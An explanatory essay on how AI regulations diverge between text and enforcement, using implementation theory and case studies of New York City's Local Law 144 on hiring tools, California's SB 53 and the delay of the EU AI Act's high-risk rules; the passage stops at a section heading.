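# AI rules on paper and in practice: how enforcement departs from the text

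## What lies between a written rule and its effect?

A written rule rarely matches the practice under it exactly. Legal scholars call the first the law in books and the second the law in action, after a 1910 article by the American jurist Roscoe Pound. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because governments have adopted many AI rules in a short time. Some of those rules have changed company behaviour far less than their wording suggests, and a few have changed it more.

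Pound's article opens with a scene from *Huckleberry Finn*. Tom Sawyer and Huck want to free Jim by digging under the cabin that holds him. Tom has read that prisoners always dig with knives, so they use knives until about midnight, when their hands are blistered and the hole has hardly grown. Tom then asks Huck for a knife, throws away the one Huck offers, and asks again. Huck understands and hands him a pickaxe, and Tom goes on digging without a word. Pound thought lawyers had done the same for centuries, keeping the old rule but doing something else under its name.

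In *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, a French translation of Pound's article with a commentary, Decoux repeats another scholar's remark that people now cite the article more for its title than its content. That is a pity, because Pound's examples show that the gap between written law and practice runs in both directions. American law in 1910 forbade couples to arrange a divorce between themselves, but in practice they divided the property, one of them alleged mental cruelty, and the judge approved the divorce. In cases about injuries at work, the written law favoured the employer, but juries often found for the worker because they thought industry should pay for the harm it did. The gap could also depend on whom the official was dealing with. The textbooks protected suspects from interrogation before trial, but police interrogated poor suspects anyway, sometimes brutally. Pound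 added that nobody would try this on a rich man suspected of breaking the antitrust laws.

A rule softens when it comes to demand less in practice than its text requires. Suppose a city orders landlords to hire an auditor each year for the software that sets their rents, but the city's inspectors accept a one-page letter from the software's seller as an audit. A rule hardens when it comes to demand more than its text requires. Suppose a state asks companies only to notify it before they launch a chatbot, but app stores refuse to list any chatbot until the state has answered the notice, which takes four months. Neither text has changed, so rereading them would not reveal the difference.

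### From adoption to company conduct

Pound blamed the gap mainly on lawyers' habits of thought, then on over-rigid legislation, and lastly on slow and costly administration, to which he gave only a few lines. Administration probably deserves more attention in the case of AI rules, because much of what they require depends on decisions that officials make later. The steps are easier to follow with an invented law that requires every company offering a chatbot to the public to test it for dangerous advice to children and to fix any problems the tests find.

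Legislators choose a rule's words, and a phrase such as "adequate testing" leaves much of the decision to whoever interprets it later. They also set the starting date, the maximum fine and the budget. Implementation covers everything people do after adoption to make a rule work, though some scholars say it starts later. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), an early article on the subject, counts implementation as starting only once a legislature has passed the law and committed the funds. By that definition, implementation of a chatbot law cannot start until the law is funded.

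A government, usually through a minister, then has to name the authority that will apply the law. A data protection office, a consumer agency and a telecoms regulator would each interpret the chatbot law in light of their existing duties, and they would differ in enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise and legal powers for the job. If the minister names no authority, parents have nowhere to send a complaint.

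Next, the authority's officials publish guidance on how they interpret the rule. Guidance isn't binding, but companies follow it because it describes what the officials will look for. It could soften the chatbot law by leaving out chatbots built into other products, or make it stricter by expecting outside testers, whom the law never mentions. Technical standards fill in the remaining details, such as how many test conversations are enough. Engineers from the regulated companies often sit on the committees that write these standards, so some of the discretion (the freedom to decide whether, when and how strictly to apply a rule) moves to private parties. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, works largely at this step when it supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

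Some laws also require a company to make a filing or get a licence before it can offer a product. An official has discretion over whether the papers are complete and can send them back with more questions. The official can block a launch without ever refusing it, because the company cannot launch while it waits. If a company cannot in practice launch until the authority accepts its filing, the filing is a de facto licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the filing procedure for public AI services there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, decides on licences to export advanced AI chips.

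During monitoring after launch, inspectors choose which companies to examine, and they rely heavily on complaints, press reports and companies' own reports. Companies therefore have some discretion here too, because their staff decide which test failures are serious enough to record.

If an inspector finds a problem, the heads of the authority decide what to do. Enforcement means the steps an authority takes to make a particular company obey, from a letter with questions to an order or a fine. Most authorities can also drop a case or settle it.

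A company that dislikes the result can appeal to judges, who can narrow a law a great deal. Pound counted 377 statutes that American courts had declared unconstitutional in five years, although under their own doctrine they were supposed to do so only where the conflict with the constitution was beyond reasonable doubt. Even if the company never appeals, an authority that expects four years of litigation may accept a smaller settlement at the start.

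The company makes the final decision. Its lawyers and product managers can run the tests the law requires, run far more, take the chatbot out of the country, or do nothing and wait. They often decide early, based on a draft law or a rumour about the guidance, so the steps above do not always happen in that order, and a company may change its product before any authority exists.

### Why practice departs from the text

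Scholars explain the gap between a written rule and its effect in several ways, and their explanations lead to different expectations about a new rule.

*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1973, third edition 1984) was the first book to make implementation famous as a subject. It followed a plan by the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. The agency would pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire. In O'Toole's retelling, *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the money was available, local people seemed well disposed and there was little conflict, yet almost nothing had happened after several years. Pressman and Wildavsky traced this to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character" rather than to a villain: a long series of participants had to give approvals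 and clearances, and then keep to agreements they had already made. They called this "the complexity of joint action".

O'Toole is only partly persuaded. The two claimed that no earlier literature existed, which O'Toole calls dubious, and they fitted the theory to the story after the fact. One failed project, explained afterward, is good evidence that a policy can fail without opposition, but little evidence of how often this happens. Still, an AI law that needs standards committees, national authorities and outside auditors all to do their part looks much like the Oakland project, and one would expect similar trouble. A plain ban that a single agency can apply looks much less like it.

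The same complexity can also make a rule stricter in practice, which the Oakland case does not show. Each extra clearance weakens the rule if the state needs it before it can act, but makes the rule stricter if the company needs it before it can sell.

Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about people at the bottom of the organisation, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who deal with the public directly and have far more work than time. They cannot do the job as the rules describe it, so they invent routines. They limit demand, lower their idea of what the job requires, and change how they think about the people they serve. Lipsky argues that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". This can happen without anyone opposing the official policy. In the late 1960s the American life insurance industry promised funding for Black neighbourhoods,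 but its staff processed the loan applications in the usual way, and the money tended to go to people who could already get credit.

Writing more rules does not reliably narrow the gap between a rule and its effect, and may widen it. Lipsky points out that police officers could not arrest people for every offence they see, so they have to choose. American civil-rights compliance officers had so many duties for their resources that they were free to set their own priorities. Their position is probably the closest to that of an AI regulator with forty obligations to supervise and a dozen staff. Managers can limit this discretion, but only on a few points at a time, because, as Lipsky puts it, "If everything receives priority, nothing does."

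Overload mostly makes enforcement more lenient, but discretion can also make it harsher. Lipsky's example is a prison guard who reports an inmate for the offence of "silent insolence", meaning a look. Clients also adjust, often asking for less than they are owed because insisting on their rights could annoy the official they depend on. A company with a filing under review and more products to launch next year has a similar reason to avoid annoying its regulator.

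The comparison has limits. The clients Lipsky described were often poor and could not go elsewhere, while the companies under AI rules include some of the richest in the world, with lawyers who know the statute better than the inspector does. Lipsky also notes that discretion varies, and that an officer who handles gun permits has rather little. How much an AI official has will depend on whether the criteria can be checked, like a date or a chip's speed, or require judgment, like whether a test was adequate.

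Unlike both of these accounts, responsive regulation allows for an authority that goes easy on purpose. Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), observed that American regulation of business was often ineffective although its tone was more adversarial than in other countries. They proposed mixing persuasion with punishment, and drew the mixture as a pyramid. The authority starts at the wide bottom, with conversation and appeals to the company's sense of responsibility. If that fails, it moves up to warnings and penalties, with the harshest measures at the narrow top, and it moves back down when the company cooperates. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement of recent times.

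Persuasion at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid works only if the sanctions at the top are real. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, explains that taxpayers know the authority can use coercion, and that most of them comply after persuasion and education alone, provided that people regard the authority as legitimate. On a web page about the model, Braithwaite lists later studies as evidence that it works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. Because Braithwaite invented the model and chose the studies, the list deserves some caution. The approach is also hard to apply to AI. An inspector who escalates when a company stops cooperating has to be able to tell that it has stopped, and with a complicated AI model, a thick folder of test results may look like cooperation whether or not the tests were any good.

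Some rules are adopted mostly for the message they send. Pound thought it well known that legislatures passed some laws only to please voters, with no intention that anyone would apply them. But he complained that lawyers liked this explanation too much, because it blamed politicians for the whole gap between text and practice. Scholars use "the expressive function of law" more broadly, to mean what a rule does by declaring that some conduct is wrong or expected. Such declarations can be empty, but they can also work. A no-smoking rule in a restaurant needs few inspectors if the other diners object to smoke. People have to roughly share the message, though. Pound mentions laws that punished giving a cigarette to an adult more severely than blackmail, and doubted that jurors, prosecutors or even judges felt much duty to respect them.

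### Enforcement, compliance and effect

Suppose the authority that enforces the chatbot law has issued no fines after two years. Any of these accounts could explain this. The authority may lack a required approval, its staff may be busy with other duties, persuasion may be working, or the legislature may never have wanted more than the announcement. Commentators tend to say that such a law "isn't working", which mixes up three different things.

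*No enforcement* means that the authority has done nothing to make particular companies obey a rule. Compliance means doing what the rule requires, whether or not anyone enforces it. Companies comply because their lawyers advise it, a business customer has written the requirement into a contract, or their staff think children should not get dangerous advice.

*No compliance* means that companies are not running the tests. This can happen even under vigorous enforcement, if companies find it cheaper to pay a fine each year than to delay their products, or if they have tied up every order in court.

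A law has *no effect* if the world is much as it would have been without it. This can be true even if every company complies fully, either because they all tested their chatbots before the law existed or because the tests miss the harmful advice. A law can also have an effect without any company running a test or receiving a letter. One company might withdraw its chatbot from the country, and another might close its chatbot to anyone under eighteen so that the law no longer covers it. Children in that country would then use different products, or none.

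The three also differ in how easily an outsider can observe them. Enforcement is the easiest to count because authorities usually announce their fines, and people often use it as a proxy for the other two. Measuring compliance requires checking a sample of companies, including ones nobody has complained about. Effect is even harder to measure because it requires estimating what companies would have done without the law. If the law covers every company in the country from the same day, there may be no unaffected companies there to compare them with.

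## How can a binding rule go almost unenforced? The New York hiring law

New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a small case in which enforcement, compliance and effect diverged. An outsider can follow most of what happened, from the wording of the law to the telephone line for complaints. The City Council passed it in November 2021 as Local Law 144. The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants, such as a program that reads a thousand résumés and recommends fifty people for interview. After two delays, the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

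### Duties and penalties

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Employment agencies have the same duties, as do employers who use a tool to screen staff for promotion.

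The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each group's applicants that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. The groups are the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories in federal employment reports, and combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 study of the law by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's rate is four-fifths of the men's, so their "impact ratio" is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of possible discrimination, though only as a rule of thumb.

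Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool advances women at half the rate of men complies with the law once it has published the figure and given its notices. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge of the law, confirms in its answers for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

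On paper, the penalties are large enough that most employers would notice them. A first violation costs up to $500 and a later one between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a new violation. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The real maximum could be higher because the law counts a failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation. If that means one violation per candidate, an employer that failed to notify a thousand people on its first day could owe $500,000 for that day.

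The department's main job is to police deceptive sales practices. Its commissioner told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for the law, and that the subject "was and remains" outside its scope (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

### Who decides whether a tool counts

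The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". "Substantially assist" can be read broadly or narrowly, so the department had to choose an interpretation. Under its final rule of April 2023, the wording covers three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as by a manager.

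Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring program. The first bases 40 percent of its hiring decision on the score, 30 percent on an interview and 30 percent on a writing test. It needs an audit because the score counts more than any other factor. The second weights all three equally, so it needs no audit unless it also lets the score overrule people. Someone who applies to both gets the same score from the same software, but only the first employer has to disclose using it. The first employer could avoid both requirements by adopting the second's weights.

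The department's first draft, from September 2022, covered employers who used a score to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the final rule kept only "overrule". A score that moves someone from eighth to third on a manager's list may therefore no longer count. The department said the change gave the definition "greater focus". The research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, during the second round of rule-making, that the definition was too narrow. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the public comments, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

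However, the department loosened its technical test for machine learning, which brought more kinds of software under the law. That probably matters less, because an employer that can argue about how it uses its software has little need to argue about what the software is.

Nobody checks an employer's decision that its tool falls outside the law. The employer does not have to register the decision or explain it to applicants, and the law offers no formal way to challenge it. Companies here have the discretion that Lipsky saw in overworked officials. When Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers in their study, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

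Some of the 23 may well have been right. But several employers in the study had posted statements that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. That is not enough for an exemption, because the law also covers a tool that is the most heavily weighted factor. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer in front arguing that its tool was not covered at all.

### Looking for the audits

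Wright and colleagues wanted to know what an ordinary applicant could find. They listed employers that had recently hired graduates of Cornell University, added some popular internship providers, removed companies with no presence near New York, and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They saved anything that might be an audit or a notice, and the researchers checked it. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

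The search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among the 391 employers, or 5 and 3 percent. Only 11 employers had published both. Some employers had no openings in the city at the time, but leaving them out hardly changes the result. Among the 267 that did, the search found 14 reports and 12 notices. The documents were also hard to find. Employers put them in page footers, in FAQs and among diversity statements, and students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade-press report from the law's first months, had found only five companies' results.

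The study explains why it would be a mistake to conclude that about 95 percent of these employers broke the law. Outsiders can't tell why they find nothing on an employer's website. The employer may not use a tool at all, or may have decided that its tool is outside the definition. It may have sent its notices by email, which the rule allows, or posted its documents on a page the students missed. In all of these cases, the employer could be within the law. Other employers may never have heard of the law, may be using a tool while they wait for an auditor, or may have a finished audit that they prefer not to publish, and these would probably be in breach.

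Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

Even so, some employers have probably broken the law. In a companion study, several audit firms told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The published results fit that account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, whereas people in the audit business said that many tools on the market, and possibly most, would have at least one ratio below that. Employers have reason to withhold a low ratio, because a federal regulator or a plaintiff could use it as evidence, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties, especially when the city isn't collecting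 them.

The study is limited because it covered employers of Cornell graduates, which hire mostly for professional jobs. The students also searched less than five months after enforcement began, so a later search might have found more.

The law did change some employers' behaviour without action from the department. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers who gave up the tools altogether, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants. The managers who read the résumés instead may also be biased, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for those managers' decisions.

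### What a published audit is worth

Gerchick and colleagues set out to collect and read every audit published under the law. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on this and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference does not measure breaches, but it does suggest that the public can see little of the market. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

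The audits themselves are seriously incomplete because many applicants do not state their sex or race. The department's rule requires auditors to report the number of these applicants but exclude them from the calculation, and its guidance forbids auditors to estimate the missing details. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced. If the tool also rejected 20 applicants who did not state their sex, the published ratio would stay at 0.8. But if all 20 were women, the women's actual rate would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues show that the tools' ratios could often fall below four-fifths once the missing applicants are accounted for.

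They also criticise the use of invented "test data", for which the department set no standards, and the opaque way some audits combine data. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' applicants if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The resulting ratio may not describe hiring at any one of those employers. An employer can therefore comply fully and still tell applicants very little about the tool that will score them.

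### The hotline and the 32 companies

The department mostly waited for complaints, and Mayuga testified that it had not received many. Its guidance asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, along with any notice they received. An applicant who received no notice usually doesn't know that a tool was used, so the employers who hide the most are the least likely to attract a complaint.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general information and complaints line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 75 percent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. According to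 Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. City staff did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. The small number of complaints is therefore almost no evidence of whether employers were complying.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The auditors then reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and the public posting. The department has not confirmed these, and some companies may have had more than one. A plausible explanation for the large difference is that the department had not used its formal workbook for such investigations or consulted the city's technology office, though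 it could have done both.

The choice of companies is more troubling than the number. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that were visibly trying to comply, and it could not have caught any that used a tool and published nothing.

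The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, proper tracking of complaints, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way of finding breaches without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible breaches the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some of them.

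The first part of that reply is weak. The department had no evidence of widespread non-compliance because it had hardly looked, and it was declining to look much harder. The point about resources is better, and Mayuga had raised it with the Council six months before the audit came out.

Sources disagree on whether the department was allowed to investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department could. The law provides for penalties and court action but does not mention how the department should find breaches. The auditors are probably right, since the department, as far as the published summaries show, defended itself by citing its budget and not a lack of power.

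Mayuga called the department's method an "education-first approach", which sounds like the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but the auditors found that the department had rarely taken enforcement action and had not checked whether employers fixed the problems.

### The department in 2026

Since then, the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and took over early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money and staff, and that it now has a research and analytics division. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards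 regulation and protections*, a report from October, describes a speech in which Levine stressed enforcing the city's existing laws.

There is little public sign that Local Law 144 is being enforced. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, offered an online complaint form and still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. When the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed developments for employers that month, its news from New York was the Comptroller's audit. The New York City Council, meanwhile, passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

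No penalty under the hiring law appears to have become public in 2026. This is only weak evidence that the department has done nothing, because an investigation can run for months before it becomes public. More staff would help with the hotline and the reviews, but less with the definition. To prove a breach, the department would still have to show how much weight an employer gave to a score, and the employer holds the records.

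### Has anyone been penalised under California's SB 53?

California's SB 53 covers the developers of the most advanced AI models and sets much larger penalties than the New York hiring law. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, the governor signed it on September 29, 2025, to take effect on January 1, 2026. A large developer must publish a framework for managing the risks of its models and follow it. According to the National Law Review, developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

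It is uncertain whether anyone has been penalised. No case seems to have become public in the law's first eleven months, but the Attorney General could be investigating without saying so.

SB 53 may work better than the New York law because only a handful of well-known companies build the models it covers, so a missing framework is easier to notice than a missing bias audit. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, and an engineer at one of these companies knows far more about its models than a rejected job applicant knows about a hiring tool.

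The weak point is that each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that promises little has little to violate. Incident reports also depend on the developer, since its staff are usually the first to know that something went wrong. The official reports on the law may not reveal much about these problems. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the emergency services office and the Attorney General start reporting annually only in 2027, and the office will give anonymised totals, which will not identify a developer that reported an incident late.

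## Why are AI laws postponed before they apply?

New York's hiring law took effect, but the European Union postponed the AI Act's much stricter rules for the same kind of software. An amending law that came into force six days before the rules were due to apply moved their starting date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Colorado's law on AI in hiring, lending and housing has had three starting dates so far, the latest being January 1, 2027.

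No authority can enforce a rule before it applies, so a postponement, while it lasts, softens a rule about as much as anything can. The postponements in Brussels and Denver are also unusually easy to see, because legislators voted in public to change the text. It is therefore useful to compare the law as legislators first adopted it with the law as it stands now.

### What the high-risk rules require

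The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, requires disclosure for some others, and leaves most alone. Most of its duties fall on "high-risk" systems. One group, listed in Annex III, is defined by use and includes software that helps decide who gets a job, a university place, a loan or asylum, and software that police and courts rely on. The other group, under Annex I, consists of AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, if a failure could hurt someone and the product needs an outside check.

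Under the high-risk rules, a company that sells a program for ranking résumés would have to look for risks throughout the product's life, check its training data for bias, write detailed technical documentation, and build the program so that it keeps logs and a person can override it. The program's accuracy and security would have to be "appropriate". The company would then have to assess the program against these requirements, register it in an EU database, monitor its performance after sale and report serious incidents. Employers who use the program would also have duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it.

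This goes a good deal further than New York's law, because a seller that found bias would have to do something about it.

### What had to exist first

Harmonised standards are meant to settle what a word like "appropriate" requires. European standards bodies write these technical norms at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies don't have to use them, but those that do get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless the authorities can show otherwise. The Commission requested the AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In December 2025, Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025), a law firm's summary, still listed the standards on data management, technical documentation and robustness among those missing.

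Most sellers of Annex III systems may assess their own systems, but certain biometric systems and many Annex I products need a check by a "notified body", a private or public testing organisation that a government has approved. A country cannot approve these organisations without a notifying authority.

Late standards make the shortage of assessors worse, because the seller of a biometric system may assess the system itself only if it has followed harmonised standards or an official substitute. If neither exists, it must use a notified body. As in the Oakland case, each participant is waiting for another.

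Finally, the Act needs a market surveillance authority in each country to inspect systems on sale, take complaints and impose fines. It also needs Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Most of these pieces were late. The dates below come mainly from *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a summer 2026 account by the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, and from the amending law.

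| What had to be ready | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| List of authorities protecting fundamental rights | November 2, 2024 | Countries reported at different speeds; all 27 had done so by June 2026 |
| Harmonised standards | April 2025 | Still late in July 2026 |
| National authorities | August 2, 2025 | 9 of 27 countries had named both kinds by June 17, 2026 |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | August 2, 2025 | Draft on September 26, 2025; no final version by summer 2026 |
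| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2, 2026 | Draft on May 19, 2026, open for comment until July 23 |
| Template for monitoring systems after sale | February 2, 2026 | The Commission now has until September 2, 2027 |

The only item that every country completed was the list of fundamental rights authorities, which only required governments to identify existing bodies.

The EU does not always delay rules until its guidance is ready, though. The Act's first bans, on practices such as manipulative AI, applied from February 2, 2025, two days before the Commission published its guidelines on them.

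### How many countries had named an authority?

Sources differ widely on how many countries met the August 2, 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Denmark's law naming its authorities took effect that day. Ireland announced some 15 authorities the following month and, according to Euronews (2025), described itself as one of the few countries fully ready. Italy's law followed in October, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026.

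In March 2026, eight of 27 countries were on the European Commission's list of "single points of contact", according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service. In April the list, on the Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, had eight names, but the Commission marked three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision, which left five. The list had the same eight names in late summer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries in June that had named both kinds of authority, twelve that were partway, and six that had named none.

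These counts measure different things. A country gets onto the Commission's list by reporting a single point of contact, the market surveillance authority that represents the country's others. It can do that without having chosen a notifying authority. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta have passed laws naming every authority but are not on the list, so the Future of Life Institute counts them and the Commission does not. The Commission lists Latvia as settled, but the Institute had found only a report recommending which bodies to appoint. Spain has had a dedicated AI agency since 2023 but had only proposed a notifying authority.

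The count for mid-2026 is five, eight, or nine, depending on the definition, or 21 if it includes draft laws and announcements. Nine seems the best figure here because the question is where the high-risk rules could have been applied in full. Germany's bill still had to pass parliament, France had only a proposal, and Poland's lower house had approved its law on June 11.

Even nine may be too high a count, because naming an authority costs a government far less than staffing one. New York had named its authority from the start. The Act requires countries to give their authorities adequate money and expertise, and the Commission can take a country to court for failing to name one, but neither provision gets inspectors hired quickly.

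### The AI Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, usually shortened to AI Omnibus. An omnibus law changes many provisions at once.

The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start only after it had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. The rules would then apply to Annex III systems six months later and to Annex I products twelve months later. If the tools never became available, the rules would start on December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028, for Annex I products. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that this left companies without a fixed date to prepare for. Companies also could not be sure that the amendment would pass before August 2026, and if it did not, the original rules would apply in the meantime.

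EU governments in the Council and the European Parliament's committees both preferred fixed dates and used the Commission's two latest dates. The committees backed their version by 101 votes to 9 in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the two sides had hoped to agree in late April, but a disagreement over the list of Annex I products delayed the deal until May. Parliament adopted the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

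| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |

For some products the sixteen months will never end. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the adopted text, keeps that exemption, ties it to the new dates, and explains that one unit sold in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. So a résumé ranker that went on sale in October 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting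 any of the high-risk requirements, whereas under the old date it would have had to meet them all from its first day. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever their age.)

The effect of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. AI software changes often, and a company that retrains its ranker every few months may lose the exemption quickly. But the exemption also gives the company a reason to describe each change as small.

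### What else became weaker, and what became stricter

Since February 2025, the Act's AI literacy duty had required companies that provide or use AI to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient understanding of it. The Commission wanted to remove this duty from companies and have governments promote literacy instead. The final text keeps a weaker duty on companies, which must now "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. A bank that offers its staff a decent course would probably comply even if most of them learned little from it.

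*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission expected its proposed change to the AI literacy duty to save businesses €222.75 million a year. That is more than half of the €429.5 million the Commission hoped to save with the whole proposal. Postponing the high-risk rules accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. Lawmakers then restored part of the literacy duty, so the real saving is presumably smaller.

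The Omnibus also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery law, which must apply by August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone.

Lawmakers rejected one proposal that would have weakened the Act and brought it closer to New York's law. A seller may decide that a product used in a listed area is not high-risk because it does only a narrow task, such as putting résumés into a common format. The Act requires the seller to document that decision and register the product. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but data protection authorities, doctors and civil society groups objected. The final law keeps the requirement and shortens the form. Outsiders will therefore be able to see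 which companies have exempted themselves, which they cannot do in New York.

Some of the new law is stricter than the old. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps built for this purpose, as well as general image generators whose design makes such images a foreseeable result and which lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Council and Parliament added the ban to the Commission's original proposal and gave companies about four months to prepare.

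The ban could probably start so soon because it needs no assessors or technical standards. It still needs someone to enforce it, and for many image apps that is a national authority, which many countries had not named by the summer.

The other change that makes the law stricter concerns who enforces it. The AI Office already had sole charge of the rules on general-purpose models. It now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from another company in its group, along with AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include Annex I products, critical infrastructure, and AI systems used by police and banks. Within its area, the AI Office can inspect premises, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. If a national authority asks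 it to investigate a system, it must say within four months whether it will act.

Enforcement against a chatbot from one of the big developers therefore depends less on whether Austria or Greece has named an authority than on the AI Office in Brussels. The New York Times put the office's safety unit at only about 40 people, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Under the Omnibus, the office shall have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still has to come from the ordinary budget negotiations.

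### Practical necessity or concession?

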